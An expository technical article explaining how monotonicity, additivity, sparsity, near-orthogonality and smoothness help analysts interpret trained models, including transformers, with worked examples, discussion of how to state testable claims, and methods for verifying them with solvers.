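# Monotonicity, additivity, sparsity, near-orthogonality and smoothness as ways to understand a trained model

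## The five properties and what each lets an analyst conclude

A trained machine-learning model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, runs a fixed calculation on them, and returns other numbers. A credit model might take a borrower's credit score and income and return a probability of default, while a language model might take a passage of text, converted to numbers, and return a score for each possible next word. This mapping is the *learned function*, and an *input* is one quantity, word or passage that the model receives. An analyst can write the learned function of a very small model on one line, but the formula for a large model has billions of constants, and nobody learns much by reading them.

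An analyst can also study a trained model by asking what sort of function it is. Monotonicity means that the output always rises when a certain input rises. Additivity means that the effects of separate inputs add up, and sparsity means that only a few inputs matter. Near-orthogonality means that the analyst can adjust one internal quantity with little effect on another, and smoothness means that small changes have small effects. Where one of these properties holds, the analyst can infer something about inputs that nobody has run the model on.

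The list comes from statisticians at the University of Hong Kong and the bank Wells Fargo, who wanted banks to be able to explain the models they use for decisions such as lending. *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2019) describes a network trained under constraints of additivity, sparsity, orthogonality and smoothness, and proposes monotonicity and a relaxed near-orthogonality as next steps. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) lists all five, with linearity as a sixth. Linearity needs no separate treatment because a linear function such as 2x₁ + x₂ is already additive and monotone and has a constant slope.

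### What a trained network computes

A neural network chains together many simple steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by constants, the *weights*, adds up the products (usually with one more constant, the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. A very common choice is the *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. After that they stay put. Here is a complete network with one ReLU unit:

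g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When x₁ + x₂ is below 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the network computes 2x₁ + x₂. Above 1, it computes x₁ + 1. So g consists of two flat pieces that meet along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Bigger ReLU networks are also made of flat pieces, but have far more of them. Sudjianto and Zhang trained one with just ten hidden units on mortgage data, and the loans fell into 62 regions, each with its own linear formula.

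Language models mostly use a larger design, the *transformer*. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, its embedding. At every token position the model then keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which starts out as the embedding. Two kinds of component add to it, layer after layer. An *attention* head takes a weighted average over the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, with the averaging weights depending on the content, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the current stream. A *feed-forward* layer works on one position at a time: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function such as the ReLU, multiplies by another matrix and adds the outcome back. At the end a last matrix, W, turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. These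 scores are the *logits*, and a final formula (softmax) converts them into probabilities for the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole thing as a sum:

logits = (embedding + all attention-head outputs + all feed-forward outputs) × W

This view comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and recent work such as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still starts from it. Transformers also rescale the stream before each component, a step called layer normalisation, so the sum is exact only if the analyst holds those scale factors fixed.

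The learned function in question need not be the whole model. It can be the mapping that one head or one feed-forward layer computes.

For the rest of this section one function will do, small enough to check by hand:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, with every input between 0 and 1

The model takes x₃ as an input but doesn't use it, so the notation below omits it. At the corners, f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 2. The small network g has the same four values and differs from f only between the corners, where f curves and g has its crease.

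### Monotonicity: bounds from the extreme inputs

A function is *monotone* in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output, so f(…, a, …) ≤ f(…, b, …) whenever a ≤ b. (If raising the input never raises the output, the function is also monotone, but downwards.) For a function with slopes, the upward case means ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 everywhere. The example's slope in the first input is 2 − x₂, which lies between 1 and 2, and its slope in the second is 1 − x₁, which lies between 0 and 1. Neither is ever negative, so f is monotone in both inputs. The definition allows the second slope to reach zero, as it does when x₁ = 1, where x₂ has no effect.

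Monotonicity lets an analyst bound the output over a whole box of inputs with two evaluations. If the function rises in every input, its output lies between its value with all inputs at their lower limits and its value with all inputs at their upper limits. For example, if x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.4 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.6, then f is at least f(0.2, 0.5) = 0.8 and at most f(0.4, 0.6) = 1.16. If the function falls in one of the inputs, the analyst swaps that input's lower and upper limits.

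Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use monotonicity to explain a model's decisions. Their example is a model that grades students by computing 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. If the mark for an optional project is higher than this score, the model uses the project mark instead, and it awards an A from 9 upwards. One student gets an A with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no project. With the homework and project marks both set to 0, the score is 9, and with both set to 10 it is 10, so the student gets an A either way. Because the model is monotone, every combination in between also gives an A, and "10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam" is a complete reason for the grade. The quiz mark can't be left out of that reason, because the grade falls to a C when the quiz, homework and project marks are all 0. The method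 tests the inputs one after another in this way, running the model twice for each, and requires no knowledge of the model except that it is monotone.

An analyst can also check monotonicity against expert knowledge. A lender expects predicted default risk to fall as the credit score rises, so a model in which it sometimes rises needs an explanation. But monotonicity concerns only direction. A monotone function can stay flat over a long range and then jump, as the grade does at 9, and its values at the corners of a box don't show where inside the box the jump occurs.

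### Additivity: one input at a time

A function is *additive* if it is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one input only:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Whatever no such sum can reproduce is *interaction*. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) defines it through changes: two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. That suggests a test with four evaluations, the mixed difference, which is zero for every additive function:

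f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1

So f is not additive. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when x₁ is 0 and nothing when x₁ is 1, so x₂ has no single effect that holds for every value of x₁.

An additive model's output is a constant plus a sum of terms that each depend on one input. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes the value of each single-input term as that input's contribution to the output. An analyst can draw one curve per input, and the curves and the constant together are the entire model. Tabulating a general function of three inputs at 11 values each takes 1,331 entries, while an additive one takes 33 and a constant.

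Even the simplest kind of interaction, between two inputs, undermines this. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes that a prediction then no longer splits into one contribution per input, because the joint term belongs to both inputs, and that no single plot shows what an input does. In the example, any division of −x₁x₂ between x₁ and x₂ is a convention. The paper also gives a real case, a model of bicycle rentals in which the hour of the day interacts with whether the day is a working day. On working days rentals peak at the morning and evening commute, and on days off they rise to one broad peak around midday. An additive model has to average the two shapes into one curve that describes neither kind of day.

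Although f is not additive, the additive function ¼ + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ is always within ¼ of it, and f ranges from 0 to 2. No additive function has a smaller maximum error. Every additive function has a mixed difference of zero, while f's differs from zero by 1, so the sizes of the errors at the four corners must add up to at least 1, and at least one error must be ¼ or more. An analyst who can tolerate errors of ¼ can therefore interpret f one input at a time.

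The transformer formula above is also a sum, with one term per component, so an analyst can measure how much each head or feed-forward layer adds directly to a logit. The logit is still not additive in the tokens, because each component takes its input from a stream that earlier components have already altered, and passes it through non-linear steps in which the tokens mix. Deleting a head therefore does more than remove its own term, since later components receive a different input and change their outputs too.

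### Sparsity: a short list

*Sparse* means that only a few of the possible items, such as inputs or terms, are non-zero or matter appreciably. A claim of sparsity has to specify which items it counts. The example depends on two of its three inputs. This is a small reduction, but the function's description would be just as short if it ignored a hundred inputs instead of one. The function is also sparse in its terms. A function of three inputs that is linear in each can have eight terms: a constant, three single inputs, three products of two inputs and one product of all three. The example has only 2x₁, x₂ and −x₁x₂.

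A network can be sparse in one respect and dense in another. In g, the ReLU unit outputs zero on the half of the square where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, but the weights on x₁ and x₂ are all nonzero. In a language model, "sparse" may refer to the tokens that affect an answer, the interactions between them, the units active at one moment, or the weights.

When only a few parts of a model matter, an analyst can describe it briefly and do every other check with less computation. For example, dropping x₃ reduces a grid of 1,331 points to 121. Most trained models give small values rather than exact zeros, so the list of parts that matter depends on a cut-off. Yang and colleagues push weights towards zero by limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values, then keep the top-ranked parts that make up 95% or 99% of the total importance.

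An input that a model ignores can still carry information, because sparsity describes only which inputs the function uses. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* notes that a variable with no influence of its own can still be useful for prediction if it correlates with an important variable and that important variable is removed. For example, a model that never receives a borrower's postcode may still get most of the same information from other inputs.

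### Near-orthogonality: changing one thing and leaving another alone

Near-orthogonality is a property of a set of directions, which the analyst has to specify, while the other four are properties of a function. A direction is a vector u, and the reading along it is the product u·x. Two directions u and v are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their cosine, u·v / (|u||v|), is zero, and *near-orthogonal* if it is close to zero. How close is a matter of choice; one simulation that Yang and colleagues label near-orthogonal uses neighbouring directions with a cosine of about 0.11.

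The example function has a pair of directions that suits it better than its own inputs do. Let s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. The directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Since x₁x₂ = ¼(s² − d²), an identity that Yang and colleagues also point to when they interpret one of their fitted networks, some rearranging gives

f = (1.5s − s²/4) + (0.5d + d²/4)

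and the interaction has gone. The function that was not additive in x₁ and x₂ is additive in s and d. Raise both inputs by 0.1 and s goes up by 0.2 while d stays where it was, so only the first bracket moves. From (0.5, 0.5) the output rises from 1.25 to 1.44. From (0.7, 0.3), where s is the same and d is different, it rises from 1.49 to 1.68. The change is 0.19 both times.

That result requires both orthogonality and additivity. Orthogonality lets an analyst set s without changing d, but their effects on the output are separate only because the function is additive along these directions. The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also orthogonal, yet x₁ and x₂ interact.

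Orthogonality does a second job, which is to pin the description down. For any non-zero number c,

x₁x₂ = [(x₁ + cx₂)² − (x₁ − cx₂)²] / 4c

so f is additive along infinitely many pairs of directions, and an analyst who found one pair would have no reason to prefer it to the next. The two directions are orthogonal only when c is 1 or −1, and both of these give the pair above. Yang and colleagues prove a general version, with conditions on the linear and quadratic terms. They add that without the constraint such models often end up with correlated or even identical directions, which makes the terms hard to tell apart. The price is some sparsity, because s and d each involve both inputs.

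Inside a language model the directions lie in the space of activations, for instance in the residual stream. A *feature direction* is one that analysts take to stand for a concept. There is room for a good deal of separation here: Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that a head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have tens of thousands, so that two heads can easily write to different parts of it and not interact. Exact right angles run out, however, once there are more concepts than dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study what happens then in a very small network:

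x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each concept is present, W compresses the list into fewer dimensions, and Wᵀ and the ReLU are used to recover it. The columns of W are the feature directions, and the entries of WᵀW are their dot products. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.1, and only the first concept is present, at strength 1. The reading for the second concept is then 0.1 instead of 0, an error called *interference*. Adding a bias of −0.1 before the ReLU removes this error but also lowers the first concept's reading from 1 to 0.9.

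That works for one stray concept, but ten at once, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the second direction, add up to a false reading of 1, as strong as if the second concept were really present. Near-orthogonality is therefore much more useful when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. In these experiments, the network stored more concepts than it had dimensions only when the concepts were sparse. When they were dense, it kept only the most important few, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest.

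### Smoothness: extrapolating a short way

A function can be *smooth* in its output or in its slope, and a claim of smoothness ought to say which.

Smoothness of the output means that a small change of the input causes only a small change of the output. The usual measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest K for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × |x − y|

holds for all pairs of inputs, where |x − y| is the ordinary straight-line distance. Any larger K also satisfies the inequality and is a *Lipschitz bound*. For a function with slopes on a region without gaps or dents, K is the steepest slope in any direction. In the example the slope has length √((2 − x₂)² + (1 − x₁)²), which is greatest at (0, 0), where it equals √5, or about 2.24. One evaluation then covers a neighbourhood: f(0.5, 0.5) is 1.25, so within a distance of 0.1 the output stays between about 1.03 and 1.47. Unlike the monotone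 bound this one needs no particular direction of travel, but it gets looser with every step away from the point.

Smoothness of the slope describes how fast the slope itself changes. Yang and colleagues use this sense when they penalise the squared second derivative of each curve. A slowly changing slope justifies extrapolating along a straight line, which means predicting the output by starting from its value at one point and adding slope times step for each input. For f, the error of that prediction is exactly the product of the two steps. From (0.5, 0.5), where the slopes are 1.5 and 0.5, a step of 0.1 in both inputs gives a prediction of 1.45 against a true value of 1.44. A step of 0.5 in both gives 2.25 against 2, so a step five times as long makes the error 25 times as large.

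Tokens are discrete, but their embeddings can change by small amounts. Ferrando and colleagues describe the slope of the model's output with respect to a token's embedding as a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to that token. They note that these slopes can be noisy, or can fall to near zero where the token still matters.

The network g shows why the two senses of smoothness should be kept separate. Its steepest slope is √5, the same as for f, so the two are equally smooth by Lipschitz constant. But the slopes of g jump from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0 at the crease. Extrapolating from (0.45, 0.45), just short of the crease, to (0.6, 0.6) gives an error of about 0.02 for f. For g, it gives 1.8 when the true value is 1.6, and an analyst could not have predicted this error by measuring the slope at the starting point.

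## Stating a property so that it can be tested

The function f = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is monotone in both inputs if they stay between 0 and 1, but not if they can go up to 2. At x₁ = 1.5, the slope in x₂ is 1 − x₁ = −0.5, so raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 3 to 2.5. A claim that a function is monotone therefore has to specify the set of inputs. With a language model, an analyst also has to choose which of the model's many functions to test, the scale of the output, what counts as "more", and how many exceptions to allow.

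### Which function

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had Google's Gemma-3-12B model decide on mortgage applications. Each prompt gave the applicant's name, credit score, income and a few loan details, and the model could answer only A for approve or B for deny. One learned function maps the credit score in the prompt to the decision, and another maps it to the *margin*, the logit for A minus the logit for B. The decision changes only where the margin crosses zero, so an input can change the margin a lot without changing the decision.

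A property can also be tested on the function from an activation inside the model to its output. Tripathy and Buckmann took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White people, and averaged the difference between their residual streams. They then added a multiple of this average to the stream at one layer and counted how many decisions changed. Changing the name in the prompt left approval rates and margins about equal, but adding the vector at a sensitive layer reversed nearly all decisions in one direction. So "race doesn't affect the decision" holds for the function that starts from the name but fails for the one that starts from the activation. However, the multiples ranged from 5 to 40, so changing a name would probably never produce the activations that caused these reversals.

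Text has no convenient numerical inputs, so analysts often use a *masked-input function*, which takes a choice of which words or passages to keep and returns the model's output with the rest masked. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The sequel truly elevated the original". If the analyst keeps words 1, 2, 5 and 6, the model receives "The sequel", two mask tokens and "the original". Each word is now an input with two values, kept or masked, and the definitions of additivity and sparsity apply directly. The output can be whatever suits the task. Butler and colleagues use the logit for "positive" for film reviews. For questions with free-text answers, they use the perplexity of the model's original answer, which measures how improbable that answer has become. They also treat attention heads as inputs, keeping some, setting the output of the others to zero,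 and recording the model's accuracy on exam questions.

A paper can easily leave the function ambiguous. For one question-answering dataset, the main text of *ProxySPEX* specifies perplexity and Llama-3.1-8B, while the appendix specifies log-perplexity and Llama-3.2-3B. Even on the same model, one of these measures can be additive when the other is not. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) illustrates how taking a logarithm can have this effect, using simulated data in which the logarithm of the outcome is a sum of two inputs plus noise. A regression finds an interaction between the inputs for the raw outcome but not for its logarithm.

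A testable claim of near-orthogonality has to specify a set of directions in a particular part of a particular network; choosing an input and an output is not enough. Sudjianto and Zhang list near-orthogonality as a property of projection weights, the constants a network uses to combine its inputs before applying a curve to the total. Two networks can compute the same function along different pairs of directions, as with x₁x₂ earlier, even if only one pair is at right angles, so testing their outputs cannot tell them apart.

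### Which inputs

A *local* claim concerns one input and its neighbourhood, while a *global* one concerns the whole range of inputs. The small network g = 2x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is additive on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 but not across it. Sudjianto and Zhang similarly rate sparse ReLU networks higher locally than globally, giving them four stars out of four for local additivity and two for global, and four for local linearity and one for global. By "global" they mean the entire dataset, which contains far fewer inputs than are possible.

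Sometimes a property should hold over only part of an input's range. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) points out that higher income usually improves creditworthiness, but exceptionally high income may come with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow. A credit model that is monotone in income only up to some level could therefore be right, but an analyst who required monotonicity everywhere would count this as a fault.

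Masking is a harder problem because a model may react to the masking itself. A six-word sentence has 2⁶ = 64 maskings, and most of them are strings that no user would send. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show an image model that finds a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas and leave the tumour in view. They measure this *missingness bias* by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs, and report that it varies with the share of the input that is masked. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, replacing the missing words with a placeholder. A linear correction to the model's logits reduced the bias, and separate corrections for different masking rates reduced it further. But a correction that depends on how many words are missing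 can create or remove interactions between words, so a result for the corrected model may not hold for the original.

Researchers disagree about what to put in place of a masked word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, and argues that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. This is plausible for a model whose training included filling in masked tokens, like the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). That paper notes that models trained only to predict the next token have not learned a state that represents "no information here".

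A poor replacement for masked text can hide the effect that the analyst wants to measure. In *OmniTrace* (2026), replacing every token of a random passage with the same average embedding lowered the log-probability of the response by 1.70 per token, whichever passage was chosen. This divides the probability of a typical token by about 5.5. Using blank tokens instead lowered the log-probability by only 0.03 per token. A claim about masked text should therefore specify the replacement, and it is more convincing if it also holds with a different one.

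### Which output scale

When a model can give only two answers, the probability of "approve" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the margin. The probability always rises with the margin, so if the margin never falls as the credit score goes up, neither does the probability. Additivity in the margin, however, does not carry over to the probability. Suppose a good credit score and a high income each add exactly 2 to the margin, whatever the other is. The table gives the results for three applicants who start from different margins.

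| Margin with neither, score only, income only, both | Probability of approval | Mixed difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.881, 0.982 | −0.28 |
| −2, 0, 0, 2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 |
| −4, −2, −2, 0 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.119, 0.500 | +0.28 |

The mixed difference in margins is always zero. In probabilities, the two advantages together add less than the sum of their separate effects for the applicant who starts at 0, and more than that sum for the one who starts at −4. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls this a "mechanical" interaction, because it comes only from the curved relationship between margin and probability.

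Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add up. In one of their examples, the risk of lung cancer was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked as for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 10.2 times as high for people exposed only to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for people exposed to both. The last figure would be 30.9 if the extra risks added up and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The data clearly contradict multiplication but are compatible with addition, so whether smoking and asbestos interact depends on the scale. For public health, they favour the additive scale because it concerns the number of extra cases. They also warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret.

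Some interactions remain on every scale. If a treatment helps one group and harms another, no increasing transformation can make its effect the same in both. The interaction in f also remains, because x₂ has an effect when x₁ = 0 and none when x₁ = 1, and that stays true after any increasing transformation.

The margin is a difference between two logits. A single logit is a less reliable measure because it can rise while the token's probability falls. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows that a token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on the whole vocabulary, and this term cancels only when the analyst subtracts one token's log-probability from another's. Suppose the logit for "approve" rises from 2 to 3 while the logit for "deny" rises from 0 to 4. If only these two answers are considered, the probability of "approve" falls from 0.88 to 0.27.

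Lipschitz constants change with the scale too. The slope of the probability curve is p(1 − p), which is never more than ¼, so a Lipschitz bound of 4 on the margin guarantees a bound of 1 on the probability. But a bound on the probability doesn't guarantee one on the margin. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 is only 0.0009, but it raises the margin by 2.3.

Which scale to use depends on the comparison. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements by language models, uses log-odds because the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of its examples, and shifts in probability there would be too small to see. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports differences in probability, because comparing unnormalised logits across prompts can mislead.

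### What "more" means for a text

A credit score is a number, so "higher" needs no explanation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) also used numbers, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast quantities such as the total number of new medicines the US drug regulator will approve by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. This total can't be lower for a later year.

Most texts have no number to rank them by, so the analyst has to supply an order. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses logical consequence. If event P implies event Q, the forecast for P must not be higher than the forecast for Q. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) orders prompts by strength, so that "The medication has side effects" ranks below a version with severe side effects and a need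 for medical supervision. This order is partial. Many pairs of sentences have no ranking, and a claim of monotonicity doesn't apply to them. The expected direction depends on the output. The stronger sentence about the medication is less likely to be true, since it implies the weaker one, but it should lead to more cautious advice.

Cooper and colleagues also define an order on activations, using a set of directions chosen before training. One activation counts as stronger than another if its reading is at least as high along every direction. Their monotonicity claim covers only the feed-forward layers they built to respect this order. They leave attention unconstrained so that it can handle words like "not". For a masked-input function, "more" would mean keeping more words. There is little reason to expect monotonicity in that case, since restoring a "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

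Even with a sensible order, two texts usually differ in more than the intended respect. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference is within statistical noise, so the swap gives no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Every edit changes the wording along with the fact, so they compare the edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of patient demographics and writing style in this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method can detect real effects, since it did find a gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

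### How many exceptions

Suppose that x₁ runs from 0 to 1.25 and x₂ from 0 to 1. The slope of f in x₂ is negative when x₁ is above 1, so f is not monotone in x₂ on every input. If the inputs are spread evenly, the slope is at least zero on 80% of them, and its average is +0.375. Raising x₂ can lower the output by at most 0.25, so f is monotone on every input if drops of up to 0.25 are tolerated. Someone who says "f is monotone in x₂" might mean the claim about the percentage, the average or the tolerance. The percentage and the average also depend on how the inputs are drawn. A lender whose customers all have x₁ above 1 would see the output fall whenever x₂ rose.

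*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tests whether a language model that judges texts has a higher agreement rate when it is more confident. It measures the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is 0 for a perfectly monotone relation and about 0.5 for a random one. For Qwen2.5-72B on one dataset, this share rose from 0.14 to 0.34 as the number of candidate texts grew. These figures count as a pass or a fail only against a limit, and an analyst who sets the limit after seeing the results can always make the model pass.

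Paleka and colleagues set their tolerance for inconsistency using an example that a reader can judge. A forecast of 48% on one run and 50% on the next is no reason to discard a model, so they allow inconsistency up to the equivalent of giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. Their score is the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and the same discrepancy scores higher when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite score about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01, which also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, score nearly six times as much. Some measures have a built-in tolerance whether or not the analyst wants one. For example, a count of changed answers stays the same when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

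### A claim that can fail

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a template for claims about language models. Each claim specifies a behaviour, how often it occurs, an edit to the prompt and a predicted change of at least 30 percentage points. In one example, a model misdescribes the range of a piece of code in about 87% of its responses, and the edit renames the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Since the rate can't rise by 30 points from 87%, the claim is true only if the edit lowers it to about 57% or less.

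"The language model is monotone in credit score" has none of this detail. If somebody finds an applicant who does worse with a higher score, a defender can reply that the margin hardly moved, or that approvals still rise on average. Tripathy and Buckmann's own check was of the average kind. They plotted the approval rate for each band of credit scores, and that rate can rise from band to band while some applicants do worse. Here is a version that can fail:

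> Gemma-3-12B is given Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage prompt and can answer only "approve" or "deny". The details of each application other than the credit score are drawn at random from their ranges. Raising the credit score by one band, with the rest of the text unchanged, lowers the margin by more than 0.1 in at most 1% of cases.

The prompt has 20 bands of credit scores, so each application gives 19 comparisons. The claim is false if the margin drops by more than 0.1 in over 1% of the comparisons across all applications. A drop of 0.1 in the margin lowers the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points.

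## Choosing between proof, counterexample search and sampling

To check a claim about a learned function, an analyst can try to prove it, search for a counterexample, or test a random sample. A proof covers every input in the stated range, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A *counterexample* is an input, or a pair of inputs, on which the property fails. One counterexample refutes a claim about every input, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim. With a random sample, the analyst can put a statistical upper bound on how often the property fails. Each comparison takes only a few model runs, but a sample usually misses rare failures.

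An analyst can check near-orthogonality without proof, counterexample search or sampling, because a set of directions is a finite list and the cosine between every pair can be computed. The other four properties are claims about inputs, and there are usually far too many inputs to run the model on all of them.

### Turning a network into constraints

The small network from earlier is g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ − y, where y = ReLU(u) and u = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Everything here is linear except the ReLU. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, writes out a standard way to replace a ReLU with linear constraints and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. If u always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the constraints are

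y ≥ 0,  y ≥ u,  y ≤ U·a,  y ≤ u − L(1 − a)

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = u, so the ReLU is on. With a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, so it is off. In g, with both inputs between 0 and 1, L is −1 and U is 1. A ReLU needs no switch if its u can't change sign.

To check that g is monotone in x₂, the analyst writes down two copies of the network with the same x₁. The second copy has an input x₂′ that is at least x₂, and the analyst adds the requirement that its output be lower. This requirement simplifies to y′ − y > x₂′ − x₂. The two switches have four settings:

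- Both off: y and y′ are zero, so x₂′ − x₂ would have to be negative.
- Both on: y′ − y equals x₂′ − x₂ and can't exceed it.
- Only the first on: y′ − y is zero or negative, so it can't exceed x₂′ − x₂.
- Only the second on: the requirement becomes x₁ + x₂ > 1, but then the first ReLU would be on too.

The four cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the square, and none contains a counterexample, so g is monotone in x₂ on the whole square. The same approach can check other properties. Two copies are enough to check that the output ignores an input, or that it obeys a Lipschitz bound if distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs, which keeps the constraints linear. Additivity takes four copies, one for each term of the mixed difference.

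The number of settings doubles with every switch. Two copies of the ten-unit mortgage network could need 20 switches, which have over a million settings. Solvers avoid trying them all by first letting some switches take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. If it has no solution, the solver can discard every setting it covers. This shortcut doesn't settle the question for g, because with both copies at (0.5, 0.5), the relaxed constraints allow y = 0 in one and y′ = 0.5 in the other, a violation that the real network can't produce. The solver then has to fix the switches one at a time, a method known as branch and bound.

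*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) uses a different encoding. It turns each ReLU into two logical statements, "if u > 0 then y = u" and "if u ≤ 0 then y = 0", and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that combines logic with arithmetic. Given enough time, either kind of solver returns a counterexample or proves that none exists. On a model of cars' fuel economy, finding the worst pair of inputs for one monotonicity claim took about 48 minutes, but only a few seconds when one of the two points was fixed in advance. A claim about one particular applicant can therefore be much faster to prove than the same claim about all applicants.

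### Why no solver is fast on every network

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in a given input is *co-NP-complete*. This means two things. First, whenever the answer is no, there is short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The evidence lists which ReLUs are on and off in the two runs, and once these are fixed, only linear constraints remain. Nobody knows of equally short evidence that works for every monotone network. Second, every other problem with this kind of evidence can be translated into a question about monotonicity. A method that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on all of those problems too, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

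The result for ReLU networks is not new. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, had already proved it for a wider family of monotonicity rules. The later proof is more explicit, and it starts from a logical formula such as

(A or B) and (not A or not B)

Each bracket is a *clause*, and the formula is satisfied if some choice of true and false for A and B makes every clause true. Deciding whether a long formula of this type can be satisfied is a famous hard problem. Wurm builds a ReLU network from the formula in four steps:

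1. Each letter gets an input z, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One part of the network computes 2(z − ½) for "A" and another computes 2(½ − z) for "not A", both limited to the range from 0 to 1.
2. For each clause, the network adds up the values of its parts and caps the total at 1.
3. The network adds up the clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, this total, M, is the number of true clauses.
4. The output is q(z) = ReLU(M − (m − 1)), where m is the number of clauses.

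With A true and B false, both clauses are true, so M = 2 and q = 1. With A and B both true, M = 1 and q = 0. For inputs between 0 and 1, M is never higher than the number of clauses that become true when every input is rounded to 0 or 1. At (0.8, 0.4), for example, M is 0.8 and q is 0. So q is zero everywhere exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. Adding the clauses (A or not B) and (not A or B) would make the example impossible to satisfy, since each of the four choices of A and B would then make one clause false.

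The last step adds an input t between 0 and 1:

h(z, t) = ReLU(q(z) − t)

The claim to check is that raising t never lowers h. If the formula can't be satisfied, q is always zero, so h is too, and the claim is true. If it can be satisfied, then q = 1 for some z, and at that z, h falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, so the claim is false. A fast method for deciding monotonicity for every ReLU network would therefore also give a fast way to decide whether any such formula can be satisfied. Wurm uses a similar argument to prove that deciding whether a network ignores certain inputs, the strictest form of sparsity, is co-NP-complete.

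This hardness concerns the worst case. Unless the common belief is wrong, no method is fast on every network. But the proof uses networks made by translating logical formulas into weights, and credit models aren't built that way, so a particular trained network may be easy to check.

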